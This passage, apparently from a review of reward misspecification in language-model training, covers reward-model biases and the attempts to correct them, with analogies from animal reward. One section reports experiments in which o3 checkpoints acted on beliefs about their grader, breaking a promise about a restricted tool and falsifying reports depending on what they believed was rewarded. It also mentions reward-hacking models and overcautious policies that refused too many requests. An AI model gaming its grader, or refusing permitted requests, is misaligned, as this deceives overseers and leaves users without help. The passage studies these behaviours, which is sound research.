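This explanation is incomplete. If answers with code and answers without it each kept the same accuracy, moving from 65% code to 100% would raise overall accuracy from 49.4% to 60.9%. That gain of 11.5 points is about half the gain from training with the random reward. The rest must come from answers of each kind becoming more accurate, or from code helping most on the questions where the model had not been using it.

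*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that Qwen models had seen many of the test problems during pretraining, so almost any training that reinforced their existing habits could bring back memorised answers. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of the same process inside Qwen models, but not in Llama or OLMo models. Shao and colleagues' own results partly fit this account. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

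Neither memorisation nor clipping explains every result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes a policy's outputs less varied and provides very little learning signal. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model too, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle. It also reports that a general-purpose Qwen model improved while using less code, so code use cannot explain all the gains.

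The baseline may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require beating the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant one could sometimes greatly raise its initial accuracy. Some of the 21.4 points may therefore be ability the model already had but the first measurement missed.

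The effect depended heavily on the starting model. Random, wrong-answer and box-only rewards nearly always failed with Llama and OLMo models. In Chang and colleagues' instruction-following experiment, random rewards left the larger Qwen model almost unchanged and made the smaller one worse.

Partly random rewards can also train a policy well, and their success is easier to explain. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under accurate rewards. Most questions still rewarded the correct answer, so training favored correct answers on average. A Llama model trained the same way collapsed when the reward was reversed on only 30% of the questions.

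An improved policy is weak evidence that its reward distinguished good outputs from bad ones. The improvement may come from behaviors the policy already had, from a reference answer, or from the penalty that keeps its text sensible. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that even correct rewards mostly increased the likelihood of solutions the original model could already produce. To attribute the improvement to the reward, a developer has to train the same model on a length-only or random reward as a control and test both trained models on new problems.

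### Models that reason about their grader

All the results so far concern features that training happened to reinforce. A capable model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo. In one of their examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data next to the request mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

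The researchers trained models on synthetic news articles, papers and textbooks written as if certain facts about the grader were true. Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants works badly, since the model may not believe it. Reading a model's reasoning is also an unreliable way to measure whether it acts on its beliefs about the grader, because it can act on a belief without writing it down.

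The experiment used two copies of each model. One copy's documents implied that the grader prefers one style of Python loop while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the first style than the second copy does. For example, if the first copy uses it in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that favored one style regardless of its documents would have a gap of zero. Giving the grader and the other authority opposite preferences also helps distinguish obeying the grader from assuming that everyone wants the same thing.

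The team applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise over the run. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, the gaps stayed small and comparatively flat, so the models had not simply become more obedient overall.

In another test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. The documents implied either that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means or that it rewarded honesty. The early version of o3 behaved similarly under both beliefs. The late version's honesty depended strongly on which it believed, and the same thing happened in a second test, about falsifying regulatory reports.

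The researchers checked the method on models with known dispositions. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which agreed with Redwood's view that it had learned the habit less deeply.

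The o3 results come from a single training run, and the researchers had to instil the beliefs artificially, so the results don't show how often a released model would act this way. But they show that a policy can favour a feature because it believes the grader rewards it, even if the grader never has. Højmark and colleagues point out that a high score on an honesty test is therefore hard to interpret, since a model that is honest and a model that believes the test rewards honesty would give the same answers.

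## Attempts to remove surface features from the reward

A policy learns to add surface features because they raise its reward, so developers have tried to remove them from the reward. They can change the comparisons a reward model learns from, change how it learns from them, or edit the trained reward model. Each approach has reduced some of the biases it targeted. Showing that the policies trained afterwards are better is harder, because training can instead reinforce another feature that nobody measured.

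### Changing the comparisons

Preference data contains few pairs in which the better answer is plain and the worse one formatted. Counterfactual augmentation creates such pairs artificially.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models for the five features on which they had compared them with human voters. They started from the public dataset used to train those models. To correct for jargon, for example, they found pairs in which neither answer contained any. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add jargon, and the researchers added a new pair in which the original chosen answer beats the rewritten one. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the new data from differing too much from the old, then trained the reward models further on the result.

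Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points, or about three pairs in a test of fewer than a hundred. Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers slightly less often. Overcorrection is likely because the added feature appears only in the losing answer,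 so the new pairs train a reward model to penalise it whether or not the model had favoured it too much before.

GPT-4o wrote both the training and test pairs, so some of the improvement may come from recognising how GPT-4o adds jargon. The researchers also acknowledge that RewardBench only coarsely measures how useful a reward model will be in practice.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, add no new pairs and instead change how much each existing pair counts. Before training, fixed rules produce copies of each chosen answer with, for example, plainer formatting or fewer stock phrases. The rules discard copies that differ too much from the original, and in mathematics and code they also require the numbers to stay the same. During training, the current reward model scores these copies. Let m be the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, and mₖ the lead when copy k takes the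 chosen answer's place. The pair's sensitivity s and weight w are

s = average of |m − mₖ| + μ × (share of copies with mₖ < 0)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where μ is an extra penalty for copies that reverse the preference. Training multiplies the pair's usual Bradley-Terry loss by w.

Suppose μ is 0.2 and each pair has one copy without the bold type. In one pair, removing the bold cuts the chosen answer's lead from 0.9 to 0.5, so s is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. In another pair, removing the bold turns a lead of 0.3 into a deficit of 0.1. The change is again 0.4, but the preference has reversed, so s is 0.6 and the weight is 0.4.

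On RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, this method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons changed by at most 0.2 points. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with no weights. They explain that a reward model does not yet rely on shortcuts at that stage, so its sensitivities identify the wrong pairs.

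Better data appears to help more than reweighting. Skywork's Qwen3-based V2 reward models of the same sizes, trained on a much larger and more carefully checked dataset, get 68% and 70% of the Hard comparisons right. Reweighting can reduce the influence of misleading pairs, but it cannot add pairs in which the answer with better substance has the less appealing style.

### Separate parts for quality and length

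Another approach lets the reward model learn about length, but in a separate part that the developer can remove. *ODIN* (2024) puts two linear heads on the same hidden state. As Lamparth and colleagues describe it, training makes one head's output correlated with length and the other's uncorrelated. The developer then discards the length head and uses the other, the quality head, as the reward.

A score that is uncorrelated with length can still depend on it. In the earlier linear example, substance and length had a correlation of 0.5, so a perfect measure of substance would also correlate with length at 0.5. To bring that correlation to zero, the quality head would have to subtract half a point for each unit of length. It would then give a lower score to the longer of two equally good answers.

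The evidence on ODIN is mixed. In the original experiments, policies trained on the quality head outscored ordinary ones at the same answer length. Bu and colleagues later reimplemented the method on WebGPT and found no advantage. A language model judge preferred the ODIN policy's answer 28% of the time and the ordinary policy's 31%, but the comparison did not match lengths, and ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens against 261. They also found that separating out length with two heads more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators had preferred the longer answer. Their own version keeps the length head and learns from the prompt how much length should count. The judge preferred this version's answer 37% of the time and the ordinary policy's 28%.

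ODIN requires the developer to name the unwanted feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this with a method called CausalRM. An encoder converts the hidden state into two lists of numbers, one meant for "causal" information and the other for "non-causal" information. Four further components shape what goes into each list:

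- The reward head reads only the causal list and learns from the usual comparisons.
- A penalty on the information in the causal list discourages it from holding more than the reward head needs.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original hidden state from both lists together, so whatever the causal list omits has to go into the other one.
- An adversary, which is another small head, learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal list. Training reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before applying it to the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the adversary fail.

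This objective does not separate causes of quality from spurious correlates. If longer answers win more often in the training data, length helps predict the labels, so the adversary pushes length out of the non-causal list and the preference loss rewards keeping it in the causal one. The information penalty may exclude weak predictors, but it does not distinguish spurious predictors from causal ones.

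CausalRM did better in tests than one would expect from this argument. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of training dialogues. They then tested the reward models on answers where the phrase was equally common among chosen and rejected ones. Accuracy was lower than after training on the unaltered dialogues, by 11.4 points for a standard reward model, 4.0 for an earlier method with an information penalty but no split, and 1.7 for CausalRM. The researchers call this a test of sycophantic bias, but a stock phrase is a much simpler feature than agreement with a mistaken user.

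They also trained policies to solve mathematics problems. On test problems similar to the training ones, the policy trained with CausalRM got 74.0% right, compared with 67.8% for a standard reward model, 72.5% for the best alternative method and 66.9% before reinforcement learning. These problems have known answers, so the gain is in correctness. Their evidence on length is weaker. The average score CausalRM gave hardly varied with solution length, but the short and long solutions answered different problems, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect of length.

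### Subtracting a direction from a finished model

Fein and colleagues correct an existing reward model without retraining it. To remove length bias, they collect the hidden states of verbose correct solutions and of concise correct solutions to the same problems. They subtract the average of the concise group from the average of the verbose group and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then edit the hidden state h of each new answer before it reaches the reward head:

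h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the hidden state extends along p, and α sets how much of that component the edit removes, with α = 1 removing all of it. If w is the reward head's weight vector, the edit changes the score from w · h to w · h − α(p · h)(w · p). For example, if p · h is 3 and w · p is 0.4, the edit at α = 1 lowers the score by 1.2. For a reward model that penalises length, w · p is negative, and the same edit raises the scores of long answers.

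The edit made corrections in both directions. On RewardBench 2, it lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model, which favoured long answers. It raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for Skywork Llama 8B, which had been less accurate when correct solutions were verbose. The edit also narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose correct solutions.

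For hedging, Fein and colleagues calculated the direction from pairs of answers that differed only in whether they opened with an expression of doubt. Removing that direction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. Afterwards, each model still tended to score direct answers higher on questions it could answer, but scored hedged answers higher on questions it got wrong. A similar edit reduced the effect of the correct option's position in three of the five.

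A direction can also carry useful information. In the test with statements of low, medium and high confidence, the correlation between Skywork Qwen 8B's top-scoring confidence level and its accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but dropped to almost zero at α = 1.5. For Skywork Llama 8B, full strength lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. A developer therefore has to tune the strength for each model, which requires questions with known answers.

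The length edit lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that it does no significant harm, but their statistical test allowed for a loss of up to five points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. In the breakdown by Lamparth and colleagues, DeBERTa accounts for the whole gain. Its accuracy rose by 3.6 points, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

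The researchers could not use the method to reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement with users' wrong suggestions, without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. They infer that the direction for agreeing with the user overlaps with directions the model uses to judge answers. They also class the preference for particular language models' styles as resistant to the method. They argue that style is entangled with content and has several sources that vary with the prompt, so a single direction is unlikely to capture it.

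### When optimisation moves to another feature

Even successfully removing a surface feature from the reward may not improve the policy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that surface features are correlated with one another, so removing one can shift optimisation towards the others. They call this reward bias substitution.

Penalizing length can also discourage hedging. Suppose a developer subtracts 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. A policy that drops a ten-token expression of doubt gains 0.8 points, whether or not the doubt was justified. Reward models often score hedged answers lower already, so the penalty adds to an existing incentive to sound certain.

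To test for substitution, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, using Skywork Llama 8B as the reward model. The reward was

R = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

where r is the reward model's score and λ the strength of the penalty. They trained four policies at each of three strengths, for 600 steps each. They then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions for which the policies also had to state their confidence.

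| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have seen no problem. But at λ = 8 the policies were wrong more often on open-ended questions, and their confidence was higher and less informative. Training without the penalty did not cause these problems. Sycophancy, measured by how often a policy changed its answer when a user questioned it, did not change significantly.

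The experiment is better evidence of harm to accuracy than of substitution. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points at λ = 0 to 43 at λ = 8, but 15 of the 19 added points came from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals or directly test whether the policies were gaining more reward from confidence. The four policies at λ = 8 also varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for open-ended accuracy.

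There may also have been little length bias to remove. Without the penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit during training may have restricted their growth. Setting λ = 4 made answers slightly shorter than before training, and its other effects were not clearly distinguishable from chance with four runs. The clear damage came at λ = 8, which made answers much shorter than before training. This looks more like the effect of too strong a penalty than of removing a bias exactly.

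Other evidence suggests that the feature that replaces length can vary. In a study by Miao and colleagues (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, answer quality still declined late in training despite a similar length penalty. The policies had become overcautious and refused too many requests, though the study showed this with examples and did not measure it against a policy trained without the penalty.

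### Why a fixed test set cannot detect substitution

Under the covariance rule, a feature's credit depends on the policy's answers. Suppose a reward has terms for substance, confidence and length, and the length term adds one point per unit of length. Removing that term changes the credit for any other feature f by −Cov(f, length). If the policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, this covariance is negative, so confidence gains credit even though its term in the reward is unchanged.

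The table applies this to four invented policies, all trained with the same corrected reward model.

| Covariance of length with substance | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in credit for substance | Change in credit for confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful removal |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | Better answers with a new bias |
| +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | Substitution |
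| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Suppose a developer tests the correction on a fixed set of answers collected in advance. The developer can score each answer with the old and new rewards, measure its length and confidence, and even look up its true quality. None of these numbers depends on which of the four policies will be trained, so any test result calculated from them is the same in every row. Collecting more answers of this kind or measuring more features would not change that.

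Lamparth and colleagues prove the general result with a similar construction. Four starting policies lead to the four results, while everything a fixed test could measure stays the same. The limitation applies to accuracy on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, including RM-Bench's comparisons across styles. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

The proposed test compares answers produced under the original and corrected rewards. A developer either trains a policy on each reward from the same starting point or uses each reward to select the best of many answers. The developer then measures both sets of answers for true quality and for every surface feature on a list made beforehand. The correction has worked if quality has risen and no feature other than the target has changed. If quality has fallen and another feature has changed, the correction has led to substitution.

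The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with starting policies from at least two model families. Developers should also report how the correction changes the spread of scores, because halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty for drift. The test needs a measure of true quality, which open-ended tasks usually lack, and it can rule out substitution only among the tracked features.

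Whether a length correction appears to work can depend on which answers are used to test it. The correction by Huang and colleagues (2025) fits a smooth curve that predicts score from length over many prompts, then subtracts the predicted score from each actual score. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among the 64 answers to a single prompt, which are the ones a reward model chooses between, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Compared with the answers chosen before the correction, the new choices did slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

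### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to certify that it had removed a bias without causing another problem.

In five of the works, true quality fell in at least one setting, according to the original results or the researchers' own retests. One is the projection method by Fein and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with this review. It improved the answers chosen by four reward models but worsened those chosen by AllenAI's model. Another twelve, including ODIN, reported better answers from the resulting policies but tracked too few other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. No work in the review measured how confident the policies' answers had become, although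 confidence is one of the features a length penalty is most likely to affect.

These gaps do not show that the corrections failed. Twelve works found that policies' answers improved, and some of them may have removed the surface features, though nobody has measured this fully. The proof also allows for success, since one of its four cases is a correction that works. When answers can be checked, a developer can at least establish that quality improved, as Yang and colleagues did in mathematics, even without knowing which other features changed.

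## Rewards that fire on fixed triggers

A fixed trigger keeps the condition that evolution or a programmer gave it, whereas a developer can retrain or edit a reward model that credits the wrong feature. For example, a mouse gets a reward signal when sugar reaches its gut, and a game program adds a point when a player hits a target. Each detector responds to something it can measure directly, such as a molecule or a string of characters, so its usefulness depends on how closely what it measures tracks what is good.

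### Exaggerated stimuli

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen produced the best-known evidence that innate detectors can be crude. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. When Tinbergen and his colleagues counted chicks' pecks at various models, a thin red rod with white bands near the tip drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. In similar experiments, oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than one of normal size. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

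A simple detector would behave this way if it added up a few features, such as redness, thinness and contrast, with no upper limit on any of them. The rod has more of all three than a real bill. In a gull's nest, a thin red object in front of a chick is nearly always a parent's bill, so there was little selection pressure for a detector that rejects rods. Gao and colleagues gave much the same explanation for policies that write overlong answers.

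These experiments measured pecking and brooding, which are responses to a stimulus. They did not test whether the birds would learn to seek the stimulus out, so they are only indirect evidence about reward, though they are good evidence of coarse detection.

### How mice tell sugar from sweetener

Other innate detectors are much more selective. The sweetener acesulfame K activates the same receptors on the tongue as sugar but has no calories. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice one bottle of glucose solution and one of acesulfame K, at concentrations that made the two equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both at similar rates. Within 24 hours they had shifted strongly toward the sugar, and by 48 hours they drank almost nothing else.

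Mice that cannot taste sweetness make the same switch. De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues had already found, in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (2008), that mice without a protein needed for sweet taste could still learn to prefer sugar. Tan and colleagues tested seven such mice and five that lacked the sweet receptor itself, and both groups came to choose glucose over the sweetener. Taste still makes some difference, since mice without working sweet receptors have a weaker preference for sugar than normal mice do, according to the review *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* (2024).

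The detector responsible is in the small intestine, where a protein called SGLT1 carries glucose into the cells of the gut lining. The vagus nerve then carries a signal to the brainstem. When Tan and colleagues silenced the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar, mice still preferred both sweet solutions to water, but they drank as much sweetener as sugar.

The researchers also tried other substances, which helps to show what the detector responds to.

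| Substance | Provides energy | Glucose-sensitive vagal neurons respond | Mice learn to prefer it to acesulfame K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG, a form of glucose that the body cannot metabolise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fructose | Yes | Fewer than 10% of them | No |

The detector responds to an imitation of glucose that has no nutritional value, but not to one real sugar. Tan and colleagues conclude that it detects the sugar molecule itself rather than its calories.

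But calories may matter elsewhere in the body. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (2018) reports that mice formed much stronger preferences for flavours paired with glucose in the stomach than for those paired with MDG. Glucose infused into the vein that runs from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, while MDG did not. This suggests a second detector that acts after absorption. In *Learning of food preferences* (2021), Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues offer another possible explanation: MDG may build up in the body and produce signals that weaken the preference. They also note that galactose, another sugar, stimulates the vagus nerve about as well as glucose but is much less effective at creating a preference, so the activity of these neurons can't be the whole reward.

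Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced the signal to particular cells in the gut lining. They bred mice in which green light silences these cells, and ran a flexible optical fibre into each animal's intestine. The mice already had a stable preference for sucrose (table sugar) over the sweetener sucralose. In a one-hour test under green light, their preference for sucrose was 58.9% (50% would mean no preference), compared with 90.8% in littermates whose cells the light could not silence. The total amount they drank did not change, and their preference returned when the light was off.

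Individual cells were less selective than the animal. Of 26 cells that responded to glucose or sucralose, 14 responded only to glucose, four only to sucralose and eight to both. But the gut cells release different neurotransmitters for sugar and sweetener, so the brain can still tell them apart.

In another group of mice, the researchers used light to activate the cells instead of silencing them. They did this each time a mouse drank sucralose, and the mouse drank more. So an innate detector can distinguish two very similar sweet liquids and still fire when no sugar is present.

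Some of the evidence on the pathway conflicts. Berthoud and colleagues list several experiments in which animals with cut branches of the vagus nerve still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose. They suspect that the crude surgery spared some of the relevant fibres or that the fibres grew back. The experiments also used rodents, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (2026) warns that such experiments do not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

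### Credit for a flavour that does nothing

Even when a detector is accurate, irrelevant features can get credit. In a standard experiment that Berthoud and colleagues describe, a rat or mouse drinks a liquid with one flavour, such as grape, while a tube delivers glucose to its stomach. On other days it drinks a liquid with another flavour, such as cherry, while the tube delivers water. When later given both flavours, the animal chooses the one paired with glucose 70% to 90% of the time. This method can even turn an innate dislike of bitter or sour tastes into a strong preference.

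The grape flavouring has no nutritional value, so it is a spurious correlate in this experiment. The gut does not respond to it as it does to sugar. The animal learns to seek grape because grape reliably came with the reward. Similarly, a perfect answer checker can reinforce long answers if a policy's correct answers tend to be long. This kind of learning is useful in the wild, where the flavour of a ripe mango does predict sugar.

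### Taste as an early estimate

Sweetness on the tongue is rewarding even though the gut can identify glucose. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that taste provides a quick estimate of a food's value, which the gut later corrects. Without that estimate, an animal would have to wait for digestion to learn whether the food was worth eating, and by then it would have done many other things that could have caused the reward.

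In Dayan's model, the animal learns from a prediction error:

δ = r + (φ′ − φ) + V′ − V

V is the value the animal has learned to expect from its current situation, V′ is the value it expects from the next one, and r is the reward from the gut. φ and φ′ are the taste-based estimates in the two situations. Learning moves V by a fraction of δ.

Suppose sweetness raises the estimate from 0 to 2 when the food reaches the tongue. This immediately adds 2 to the prediction error. When digestion ends, the estimate returns to 0, which subtracts 2. These changes cancel over the whole meal, leaving only r, so taste affects how quickly the animal learns but not the value it settles on.

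Dayan simulated three flavours that combine sweetness and nutrition in different ways. The table shows a shorter version, in which a single step separates tasting from digestion and learning corrects half of each error. The values are for a cue that comes just before the food, such as the sight of it.

| Food | After 1 meal | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet, no nutrition (taste 2, gut 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
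| Not sweet, very nutritious (taste 0, gut 2) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Fairly sweet, fairly nutritious (taste 1, gut 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The sweet food with no nutritional value is briefly the most attractive of the three but ends up nearly worthless. The ordinary food, for which taste and nutrition agree, approaches its true value fastest. The sweet food's decline resembles the way Tan and colleagues' mice gradually abandoned the sweetener, although Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested all three combinations of taste and nutrition.

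The gut may respond faster than the model assumes. Buchanan and colleagues recorded activity in the vagus nerve within seconds of sugar reaching the small intestine. But food has to leave the stomach first, and inexperienced mice needed about a day to change their preference.

Sweetness is also not a perfectly fixed trigger. Dayan notes that animals come to dislike the taste of a food if they fall ill after eating it, even when the food was not to blame. Learning that a food is nutritious seems to have a much weaker effect on how pleasant it tastes, and mainly makes the animal seek it.

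The gut can correct only the errors it can detect. Fructose can taste sweeter than glucose, and the liver can turn it into fat that an animal can store. But fructose produces little reward from the gut, so the correction would lower the initial estimate of its value, which was right.

### What genes can specify

A sensor for glucose can be innate because glucose is the same molecule in every generation. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes extends this point to other rewards with a model that divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, and produces nothing useful until experience has trained it. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are largely innate, and it supplies the rewards from which the rest of the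 brain learns. In an example he calls oversimplified, squirrels might get a reward for burying nuts and people for gaining social status.

On this model, the Steering Subsystem needs its own processing of sights, tastes and smells. A dark shape growing larger above a mouse is often a bird of prey. Genes can specify a simple detector for such shapes in the brainstem and connect it to the circuit for running away. They cannot connect that circuit to the visual cortex in the same way, because the cortex learns its patterns from experience, and the genome cannot determine in advance which cortical neurons, if any, will represent an approaching bird.

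The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner has applied similar reasoning to human values. Locating the concept of a tree in a trained neural network is hard. Making people afraid of death by detecting thoughts of death would be harder, because genes would have to specify a circuit that finds the concept in a brain that has not yet formed it. Turner concludes that many human values and biases cannot be innate in this direct sense, because genes can wire a detector to the senses but not to a concept that a person will learn years later.

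One objection is that political attitudes are partly heritable, although nobody is born with a circuit for recognising a political party. Genes must therefore somehow influence how people respond to learned, abstract things. Turner replies that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, without any innate circuit for mathematics. Genes might affect how readily certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons are first connected. This answers the objection, because heritability measures how far genetic differences account for differences between people, not how genes produce them. But it also means that genes can influence what people come to value without a detector for those things.

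Byrnes also proposes how innate rewards become attached to learned concepts, which an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains using the example of laughter. A baby laughs at tickling, which combines slight signs of danger with overall safety. A separate circuit, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, learns to predict this innate reaction from activity elsewhere in the brain. As the child learns more concepts, the circuit can come to respond to jokes and awkward social situations as well.

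The essay presents the model favourably but describes its details as far from validated. It cites a finding that an unusually large share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if these regions contained many specialised innate circuits, but it only weakly supports the rest of the model, because the regions also control breathing, temperature and many other functions that require specialised cells.

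The reward in the essay's songbird example is hard to classify as either fixed or learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song or moved further from it. The bird may be born able to make this comparison, but it has to learn the song it compares its notes with.

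### Points in a game

Programmers can also write a reward directly. A game's score depends on variables inside the program, such as the number of targets hit. The computer can read those without error, so any mistake comes from the choice of variable.

OpenAI found an example in 2016 with the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the trained agent circled in a lagoon where targets kept reappearing. Each point was valid under the game's rules. The opposite error occurs when a good move earns nothing at the time. If a chess program is rewarded only for capturing pieces, giving up a queen to force checkmate looks like a mistake.

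A programmer may add bonuses for progress to help an agent learn, but these can cause new problems. In an early experiment that Dayan mentions, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in small circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its destination and not penalised for moving away. Suppose each lap takes the bicycle a metre closer and then a metre back. With a bonus of 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, it gains a point per lap. If the programmer instead rewards the change in distance, the lap earns +1 and then −1, for a total of 0. Dayan proposes the same cancellation for taste, and computer scientists call it potential-based shaping.

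### Answer checkers

In mathematics, the simplest answer checker compares the characters of the final answer with those of a stored one. Suppose the stored answer to the question of whether 91 is prime is "not prime". The checker would accept "not prime" from a policy that guessed, or from one that reasoned that 91 is even. It would reject "composite", which means the same thing, and would treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Developers can write rules that convert fractions, units and algebraic expressions to a standard form, but a correct answer in a form that no rule covers will still fail.

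A checker's error rate alone can be misleading, because the effect on training depends on which answers it gets wrong. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and, independently of correctness, half are decimals and half are fractions. The table applies the covariance rule to three checkers, none of which accepts a wrong answer.

| Checker | Share of correct answers rejected | Credit for correctness | Credit for decimals |
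|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every correct answer | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rejects correct answers at random | 50% | 0.125 | 0 |
| Rejects every correct fraction | 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The second checker only slows learning. The third has the same error rate, but it gives as much credit for writing decimals as for being right. This bias may do little harm when either form is acceptable, because the checker becomes accurate once the policy writes only decimals. The bias matters more for answers such as 1/3, which has no exact finite decimal.

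Wrong answers that the checker accepts have a similar effect when they share a feature the policy can easily produce, such as the word "python" in the arithmetic experiment Gupta and Joshi describe. Even a checker that makes no mistakes about final answers cannot detect bad reasoning, such as the wrong steps Uesato and colleagues found in solutions with correct answers. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a policy that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and the checker gives those guesses full reward.

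### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The result is exact for that input, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs.

Consider a program that is supposed to identify prime numbers but only checks for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5. Between 1 and 100, it makes just three mistakes, calling 49, 77 and 91 prime. If a developer tests it on ten different numbers from this range, chosen at random, the chance of missing all three is

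(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73

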